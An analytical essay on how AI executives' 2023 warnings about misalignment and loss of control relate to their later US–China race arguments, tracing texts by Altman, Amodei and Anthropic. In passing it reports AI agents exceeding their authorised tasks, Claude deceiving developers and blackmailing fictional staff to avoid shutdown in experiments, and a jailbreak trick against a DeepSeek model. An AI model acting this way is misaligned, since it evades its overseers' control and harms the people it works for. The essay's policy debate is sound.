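# The US–China race argument and AI executives' talk of misaligned AI

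## What AI executives said about losing control in 2023

The US–China race argument is that the United States and its allies must build the most capable AI before China does, because whoever leads in AI will gain military and economic power over the other side. The heads of leading AI companies have made this argument increasingly often since 2024. In 2023, several of the same people had warned the public that AI itself could cause human extinction. Critics say that talk of China has displaced the earlier warning. Judging that criticism requires an accurate record of the 2023 warnings, which were vaguer than they first appear.

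### Misalignment, loss of control, misuse and the race

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a small, harmless case. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to collect the coin, and nothing in its training had separated the two.

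Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain AI systems. One example, so far hypothetical, is a system that copies itself onto new servers faster than anyone can shut the copies down. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that good enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control. They also describe a passive kind of loss of control, in which competitive pressure leads people to hand important decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them effectively. A race between states could create that pressure even if no AI system misbehaved.

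Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as a criminal group that has a model write malicious code. The companies themselves distinguish misuse from losing control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how well it tests them, while losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model and whether it can see what is happening inside the model. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* also separates out risks that "do not originate with malicious humans". Its example is a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not authorised.

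Race framing presents AI development as a contest between states, usually the US and China, that one side must win. For people worried about misalignment, the danger lies in the system itself, so an American system that nobody can stop is as bad as a Chinese one. In the race framing, the danger is a hostile state whose AI does exactly what that state wants, which is closer to a fear of misuse by a government. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not.

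Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 experimental studies and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their evidence covers models released up to mid-2025, so it predates the Hugging Face incident. There was much less evidence to examine in 2023. Amodei has since written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception. The warnings of 2023 were therefore forecasts about systems that did not yet exist.

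### Who the speakers are

Six executives recur in this debate, and four of them have led companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which researchers founded after leaving OpenAI in alarm at its pace. Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He became chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, its parent company (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI and also heads the rocket company SpaceX.

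Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and won a $249 million deal with the US Department of Defense in 2022. He later moved to Meta. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use and loses sales when the US government restricts exports to China.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Nobody from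 Meta's leadership had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence does not mention China, but its signatories include Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese scientists thus took part as people facing the same problem. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for the same level of effort. Cooperation of that kind only makes sense between rivals, so the comparison implicitly left room for China as a partner.

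The signatories committed themselves to less than the word "extinction" suggests, because the sentence they signed does not give a cause. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who feared a misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field). Hendrycks's remarks, which the executives did not sign, point towards the second fear, since he listed malicious use among the immediate risks and then spoke separately of future AIs that might threaten human existence.

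The 2023 extinction warning did not ask anyone to slow down. Two months earlier, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of systems. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and Fortune (2023) noted that the warning dropped the idea of a pause. Amodei, who signed the warning, wrote in 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

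### OpenAI's proposal for an international inspectorate

Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a more detailed text, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It started from the forecast that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. "Given the possibility of existential risk," they wrote, "we can't just be reactive."

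They made three proposals. First, the leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project that major governments would set up or by agreeing to limit how fast the capability of frontier AI grows each year. Second, an international authority should oversee every effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly making weapons. The AI authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how they deploy their models. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. Third, somebody had to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three described as an open research question.

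This is much closer to a warning about losing control than the one-sentence statement is, although it doesn't contain the terms "misalignment" or "loss of control". Its first proposal also includes a version of what executives in 2026 would call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

The proposal was convenient for OpenAI in one respect. Altman and his co-founders wanted strict oversight of future systems but argued that models below the threshold should be exempt from such licences and audits. They considered the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. But Altman also sought rules that would apply sooner. In the same month, when he also testified before the US Senate, he called for a new agency to license the development of large models, Quartz reported.

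OpenAI named no country in the post. China would presumably have been one of the "major governments around the world" that might set up the joint project, and an inspectorate that could not enter Chinese data centres would have been of little use. But the post also contains most of the argument for a race. OpenAI argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps rising. Stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. "So we have to get it right," OpenAI concluded. Anyone who accepts that others will build the technology regardless has a reason to build it first, and this becomes the US–China race argument once China is named as the other builder.

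In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer retells, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a milder version of the case to the Senate in 2018, when he warned that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. The executives therefore already knew the race argument by May 2023, but they left it out of their two most prominent texts. They had also changed their nuclear comparison, from the Manhattan Project to the inspectors who came afterwards.

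### Compute, chips and export controls

The US government had already acted on the idea of a contest by restricting access to compute, the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a government that restricts both can hold back another country's AI in a way it could not by restricting ideas or published research.

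Export controls, in this debate, are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau wanted to stop China from buying high-end chips or making its own. It added certain advanced chips to its control list and required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers and for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer. Chinese-owned factories would face a "presumption of denial", while those owned by multinational companies would get a case-by-case review. Americans now also needed a licence to help such factories develop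 or produce advanced chips.

The officials cited weapons, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as their reasons, and expressed no worry that people might lose control of AI. The bureau linked the rules to a broader aim set out three weeks earlier by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who said the US should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) recounted. Here and below, a lead is the time by which one country's or company's best models are ahead of a rival's.

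A Transformer article arguing that Silicon Valley has overstated the race traces the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It names Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, as one of the officials involved. If that account is right, some policymakers' fear of very powerful AI was already mixed with fear of China before ChatGPT existed, so the people who held these fears were not simply two separate camps, one of which later displaced the other.

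Large stocks of chips are expensive and draw a lot of electricity, which makes them possible to track. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that an international inspectorate could do this, which would need China's cooperation. The export controls against China rely on the same properties of chips, but a single government can impose them by blocking sales.

### From the 2023 statement to the calls to slow down

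- 30 May 2023: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the Statement on AI Risk.
- 25 July 2024: Altman writes in the Washington Post that the world must choose between a democratic and an authoritarian AI and that "there is no third option", as Fortune (2024) reported.
- October 2024: Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, with its "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies that leads in AI and restricts rivals' access to chips.
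- 21 January 2025: Wang, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, runs a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance.
- July 2026: Huang publishes an open letter against restricting AI models that anyone can download. Two days later comes a letter in which 1,324 employees of AI companies ask for an international effort to pace AI development, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026).
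- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk replies "Dario is right", and Altman tells OpenAI's staff that the company is considering a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.
- November 2026: Amodei publishes a second part, with proposed principles for AI legislation.

This list of the most visible statements is weak evidence that the executives worried about AI, then about China, then about AI again, since a person can talk about China to one audience and about misalignment to another in the same week. Amodei raised both concerns even in the September essay, where he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

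Race talk may have replaced talk of misalignment, joined it, or simply come after it. Replacement, which critics often call crowding out, would mean that the same speakers gave misalignment less attention because they were giving China more. If race talk joined the older warning, both should appear together, sometimes in a single text. The Internet Governance Project, which is sceptical of both stories, thinks this is what happened. It considers the two stories incompatible and finds it odd that many of the big players want to believe both. If race talk simply came after, it arose for its own reasons, such as a new administration in Washington or a strong Chinese model, and any decline in talk of misalignment had some other cause.

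## Sam Altman's contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI

Altman signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023. Eleven days later, he told a conference in Beijing by video link that China should play a key role in shaping AI guardrails. "The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher," he said, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. On 25 July 2024, he made the race argument to the general public in a Washington Post op-ed. "Who will control the future of AI?" asked the United States to lead a coalition that would keep authoritarian governments from getting ahead in AI.

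### Two futures and the evidence for them

Altman starts with a choice between only two possible worlds. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits widely. In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to entrench and extend their power. He says the United States is ahead but could lose its lead because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to overtake it.

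He supports this with two facts, which Ma (2024) also reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Vladimir Putin has said that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both were seven years old, since Putin made his remark in September 2017 and China's State Council published the plan setting the 2030 goal the same year. They are good evidence that both governments wanted to lead, but they don't show how close either had come by 2024, or that either was trying to build AGI. Business Insider's article on the op-ed, *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024), reported private AI investment in 2023 of over $67 billion in the United States and close to $8 billion in China. Those figures suggest a wide gap, but Altman was writing about what governments would spend.

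He then says that if authoritarian regimes took the lead in AI, they would keep its scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves and force American and other companies to hand over user data. They would also use AI to spy on their own citizens and to build cyberweapons to use against other countries. In each case, a state misuses AI that does what its owner wants.

Altman writes of authoritarian "regimes and movements" and names Russia as well as China. Axios narrowed this to one country in its headline, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*. So did the writer Grace Werner, who replaced "they" with "[the Chinese]" when quoting his sentence about user data. The narrowing is understandable because China was the only plausible rival at the frontier, but the talk of beating China came from people describing the op-ed.

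### The four measures

The first measure is security, which for Altman means that companies and the government should stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could copy them to run the model. Altman's stated purpose is to keep the coalition's lead and let American companies innovate, though Business Insider introduced the measure as ensuring "proper safeguards around AI technology", which sounds like a safety measure.

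The second is infrastructure, which he says "is destiny when it comes to AI". He argues that laying fibre-optic and coaxial cable early kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He wants the government and companies to build far more data centres and power plants together, which he says would create jobs and a new industrial base. He also wants the country to train more AI researchers and engineers.

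Under the third heading, commercial diplomacy, Altman asks the government to clarify how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and to decide which chips, training data and code may be kept in data centres abroad, since some code may be too sensitive to leave the country. Partner countries would get open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Altman presents this as a way of exporting values along with technology.

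The fourth measure is a set of global norms for developing and deploying AI. Altman wants these norms to focus on safety and to give the global South a role, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* noted. He suggests several institutions without choosing between them. One is an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea OpenAI had proposed in 2023. Another would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, and would add an investment fund that countries committed to "democratic AI protocols" could use to expand their computing capacity. A third model is ICANN, the non-profit body that the US government established in 1998 to coordinate the internet's names and addresses.

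Altman also says that the United States will have to engage with China. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, described this as a call to cooperate on reducing catastrophic risk. Chavez's paraphrase could cover an engineered virus as easily as a misaligned system. Altman himself mentions neither misaligned AI nor loss of control. He mentions risk again only in general terms in his closing lines, which McKay quotes at length in *Sam Altman Advocates for U.S. Leadership in AI Development*. There Altman says that AI cannot maximise benefits while "minimizing its risks" unless people work to make the democratic vision prevail.

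Ma's Fortune summary of the fourth measure and the passage Axios quoted both describe the proposed institutions, but neither mentions the focus on safety or the dialogue with China, so these points did not reach many readers.

Altman was blunter in a phone interview with Axios the day before the op-ed appeared. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he said. He said he was grateful for what the White House and Congress were doing but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He wanted "data centers and power and water and manufacturing" from state governments. Asked about the coming election, he said that OpenAI would work with whoever won and that AI mattered to the country more than to either party. Axios quotes nothing from him about AI that might be hard to control.

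### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

The op-ed's title asks who will control AI, which assumes that somebody will. But OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence had called the problem of making such a system safe an open research question. If it was still open in 2024, at least four outcomes were possible, because either side might build the most powerful AI first and then either succeed or fail at controlling it.

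Altman compares two of the four cases, a democratic coalition and a dictatorship, each with AI that obeys it. Almost anyone who accepts those as the alternatives will want the coalition to hurry. In the other two cases, people have lost control of the AI, and it matters far less which country they live in. Hurrying could then make things worse by leaving less time for safety research. So the advice to move fast depends on how likely one thinks the coalition is to be able to control the AI it builds, which Altman does not estimate.

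Altman may still have worried about control, since people often leave things they believe out of an 800-word article. But a reader new to AI policy would have learned from this op-ed that the danger was foreign governments and that the remedy was to build more.

"No third option" also rules out two policies that people were seriously discussing. One was that nobody would build superintelligence until researchers knew how to control it. The other was that every country would build it under shared rules enforced by inspectors. In 2023 OpenAI had given reasons for rejecting the first policy and had proposed a version of the second. In 2024 Altman asserted that there were only two options, without arguing the point. Three months later *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against Amodei's entente strategy, argued against racing to AGI at all. It said that people were closer to building AGI than to working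 out how to control it, and that in that case both sides would lose massively if either built it.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, objects that Altman also left out some of the parties that might control AI. During the Manhattan Project, the US government took charge of American physics and told many physicists to cooperate or step aside. She argues that it could do the same to AI companies, so a democratic country might lead in AI without OpenAI having much say in how. In her reading, Altman obscures this possibility by using "we" for both himself and the United States, as if the company and the country were bound to want the same things.

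Werner calls this securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified and ordinary debate does not. Altman's language fits the term well, but his requests fit it less well, because industries ordinarily ask governments for infrastructure money, clearer export rules and better computer security. Werner shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage in it, but she objects that talk of a winner-take-all contest gives China a strong reason to speed up.

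Altman has since contrasted control by people with control by AI, which the op-ed does not do. At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in September 2026, he said that "people should run the future, not AI", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

### Whether the fourth measure restores the third option

Altman did, however, propose shared rules. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to include rivals to be useful, and he says outright that the United States must talk to China. In Chavez's view, this is pragmatism, because Altman thinks China's size and influence leave no choice but to work with it. Withholding technology from a country is also compatible with making rules with it. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the nuclear agency from its founding in 1957 and hid their weapons research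 from each other throughout.

The op-ed keeps little of the 2023 proposal. It still makes the comparison with the nuclear agency but drops the inspections, the audits and the yearly limit on capability growth. It calls that agency just one potential model and offers ICANN as another. ICANN, which keeps the internet's addresses consistent, has no inspectors and no authority to stop anyone from building anything. The investment fund would help countries acquire more computing power only if they accepted democratic protocols, which China presumably would not.

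Altman himself ranks the fourth measure below the democratic lead in AI. He writes that finding the right decision-making body is important, but "the bottom line" is that democratic AI has a lead over authoritarian AI. His closing lines make minimising the risks depend on the democratic side prevailing. OpenAI had said nearly the opposite in 2023, when it wanted safety rules to bind every major effort, whoever was ahead.

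The fourth measure weakens the charge that shared rules vanished from Altman's thinking. He still includes them as something to work out alongside winning, but he makes no proposal to wait until AI can be controlled.

### The responses in 2024 and the case for Altman

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, replied the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). In it, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that the op-ed "falls short" and called its safety component "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. He said Altman was asking for investments that would help his business and making vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future, but wasn't asking for any immediate regulation. The group repeated the complaint that October in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and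 Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024), writing that the agenda turned out to contain no concrete safety proposals.

This criticism is right on the specifics, because the op-ed contains no safety rule that a developer would have to follow. But Green-Lowe, one of Altman's harshest critics on safety, agreed with more of the op-ed than his tone suggests. He thought Altman was right about cybersecurity and export controls. Like Altman, he wanted an American lead, and he called for a debate about how America could "take the lead on AI safety". He asked for rules on bias, data privacy and "emerging AI safety concerns" but did not mention loss of control by name.

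Other commentators focused on financial motives. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to make the AI sector a "national champion", and that every emerging technology sector asks for subsidies by calling itself essential to American power. GZERO Media also noted that Kamala Harris had just entered the presidential race and made it a toss-up, so Altman could no longer count on a hands-off Republican administration. The Decoder considered Altman's worries about authoritarian control reasonable but thought his proposals read "like a wish list to boost his company's profits".

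In an essay published the same week, Mark Zuckerberg also worried about China but reached the opposite conclusion from Altman. He argued that closing American models would fail to keep them from China and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. Chavez explains that OpenAI sells access to its models and has to protect them, while Meta mostly uses AI in its own products and does not want to depend on a supplier. Each man concluded that the rivalry with China justified the policy that suited his company. This doesn't make either of them insincere, but it suggests that fear of China alone determines very little about policy.

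Altman's argument still has considerable merit. A dictatorship with powerful, fully obedient AI would be a disaster even if misalignment turned out to be easy to fix. Someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem ought to worry more about who ends up in charge. Protecting model weights also helps with both authoritarian use and misalignment, because a thief who runs a stolen model can remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. Altman also kept the idea of an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and the call for dialogue with China, although he was writing for a Washington audience with little interest in either.

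Altman's claim that risks can be minimised only if the democratic side prevails is harder to defend, because he doesn't explain how that would reduce them. One possible reason is that courts, elections and a free press can force a reckless company to change course, and dictatorships suppress all three. But courts need laws to enforce, and according to Green-Lowe, Altman was not asking Congress for any.

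### The pitch to intelligence officials in 2017

GZERO Media remarked at the time that Altman's argument was "not new". An April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, describes an earlier version, which Altman gave at a meeting with US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017. According to the article, he warned of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money for OpenAI. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings, and after one he promised to follow up with evidence but never did.

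*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. One of them concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman told the New Yorker that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way, which leaves open whether he made a similar claim. China did publish a national AI plan that year, but an openly announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

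The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed a "countries plan", under which the company would raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, suggested the plan when Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, was presenting ways to avoid a global arms race. Jack Clark, the policy director at the time, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to pay because refusing would be dangerous. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* recounts that OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said people had only batted around ideas about encouraging cooperation between nations. According to the New Yorker, documents from the period show that executives took the plan seriously and dropped it after employees talked of quitting. OpenAI's denial concerns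 this plan, not the meetings with intelligence officials.

Altman wrote on his blog in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, which describes misalignment. If the New Yorker's account of those meetings is right, he was using the China argument on officials two years later. If so, Altman, at least, was making the race argument well before AI companies' warnings of 2023, though critics often say the companies took it up afterwards. Werner, for example, contrasts the op-ed with an earlier framing of AI as a project to benefit everyone. Kanchwala reports that Altman stressed national competition to government audiences and the dangers of AGI to people who cared about safety.

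Altman already had both arguments years before ChatGPT, but in 2024 he made the one about authoritarian rivals in a national newspaper. This history is evidence against the view that he came to fear China late and that this fear replaced an older fear of AI. It does less to undermine critics who say that race talk crowded misalignment out of public debate, because the 2017 briefing was private and took up no public attention.

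## Dario Amodei's case for a lead held by democracies

Altman never explained how a democratic lead would reduce the risks of AI. Amodei's explanation is that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down and be careful without falling behind. When he first proposed a coalition of democracies, in October 2024, he was imagining a future in which AI already did what people wanted. He did not publicly connect the lead with safety until February 2025.

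### The entente strategy

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, writes mainly about how AI could cure diseases and lift poor countries out of poverty. One part of the essay deals with peace and governance, and there he recommends an "entente strategy". He took the name from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and says in a footnote that the paper sets out roughly the same plan. His argument has six steps:

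1. AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. Its developers could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".
2. Such AI would strengthen whoever holds it. Amodei expects it to improve health almost everywhere, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace. It may even favour autocrats, because it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective.
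3. A coalition of democracies should therefore get ahead. It would secure its own supply of chips, expand its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a temporary advantage would help.
4. The coalition would use its AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries that agree to support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
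5. As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same benefits as everyone else.
6. The democracies may then turn their lead into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They would also use AI to get uncensored information to people in autocracies, which Amodei hopes would gradually make those countries more democratic.

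The last step comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Amodei calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and says the plan would need extraordinarily wise decisions about when to make threats and when to make offers.

The essay barely discusses loss of control. Amodei says at the start that he will describe a world in which everything goes right, and mentions in passing that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". That limit is reasonable for an essay about benefits, but it means that the entente strategy, like Altman's op-ed, assumes people can control the AI they build. The physicist Max Tegmark rejected that assumption in *The Hopium Wars* and wrote that machines would be the only winners of such a race.

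### DeepSeek and the idea of spending a lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Some people concluded that export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models at a lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had not failed.

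Amodei argued that when an AI company discovers how to train the same model for half the price, it spends the savings on training a better one, because a more intelligent model is worth so much more. Cheaper training therefore doesn't reduce the demand for chips. DeepSeek had reportedly gathered about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and had produced a model close to American ones that were seven to ten months older. Amodei considered this normal progress. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers would struggle to hide $100 billion in chip purchases, though they can hide $1 billion.

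Export controls would then determine which of two worlds we get. If China got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with very powerful AI on both sides, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Without those chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Their temporary lead might become a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI.

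Amodei does not mention misalignment or loss of control in this essay. The danger he describes is a Chinese government with military dominance, and he does not say whether anyone in the unipolar world could control the AI. Someone who read nothing else by him could easily have concluded he had changed his mind about what to fear.

A few days later, Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls when people in AI safety, Amodei included, had warned for years about racing. Amodei replied that he still worried about a race, above all one in which the two countries were level at every stage, because neither would then have any reason to stop. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said. The United States could then perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe and still be in front.

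Amodei told Schneider that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. Accelerating leaves developers less time to be careful, whereas export controls give them more. He gives export controls on chips so much weight because, of all the measures he discusses, only they are supposed to help with both of his fears. He was less confident than he later sounded in print, saying that the approach "may be futile" and that there were "real trade-offs". He also said that he had held this view for a long time and was only now talking about it. If so, his silence about control of AI in the January essay is better evidence of what he chose to emphasise when defending a trade restriction than of what he believed.

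Amodei made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, and he hopes it will work like a medical scan, revealing whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. He wrote that export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could "spend" part of it on getting these scans to work before building the most powerful systems. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to build such systems at the same time, which would make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

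Amodei's own dates make it uncertain whether the lead would give researchers enough time. He was willing to bet that interpretability would mature within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035), but he thought the "country of geniuses" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Part of a two-year lead would not cover that gap unless the research went faster than he was willing to bet. Anthropic had the more ambitious goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The lead would matter most if the company narrowly missed that goal.

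### Loss of control in the texts of 2026

Amodei published his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. The first danger he discusses is what he calls autonomy risks, meaning misalignment and the loss of control it could lead to. He cites experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude deceived its developers after training data suggested that Anthropic was evil, and in which it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. He rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds, but he considers it "a real risk with a measurable probability".

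Two parts later, Amodei discusses China under the misuse of AI to seize power, and puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first on his list of worrying actors. He opposes selling it chips, chipmaking tools or datacentres, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. In the closing pages, he writes that building AI carefully enough that it does not threaten humanity is "in genuine tension" with democracies' need to stay ahead. If all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, he argues, authoritarian countries would carry on. He again proposes a buffer, in which democracies deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the time to build "more carefully". He expected this to allow only "a slight moderation" in the pace of development.

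By contrast, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two imagined futures. In the first, American policymakers have closed the gaps in export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, they have done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to speak of a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI.

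Anthropic says that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments may avoid regulating them "for fear of falling behind". It also says that talks with China about safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage.

The paper does not name loss of control. Anthropic writes about "safety" and "a range of risks", but its examples concern misuse. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they don't show whether Chinese developers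 are more or less likely to lose control of a model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a month later in June 2026, Amodei asks for action on both dangers at once. He proposes that independent testers examine every model above a certain compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He also asks the United States to expand and tighten its chip controls and to coordinate them with its allies. He wants the members of a democratic coalition to align their rules on the dangers of AI, including loss of control.

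This counts against the simple version of the displacement thesis, in which an executive starts talking about China and stops talking about misalignment. In 2025 Anthropic mainly asked for transparency laws, which would make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests and a power to block models, so his demands on loss of control and on chips had both grown. He left loss of control out in January 2025, discussed it that February and April, put it first in January 2026, and asked for laws about it in June 2026, a month after his company had left it out. What he and Anthropic say about it seems to depend more on a text's purpose than on its date. A weaker complaint is still possible, because a legislator who read only the January 2025 essay and the May 2026 paper would have learned a great deal about China but nothing about AI that people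 cannot stop.

### Whether a lead would make AI safer

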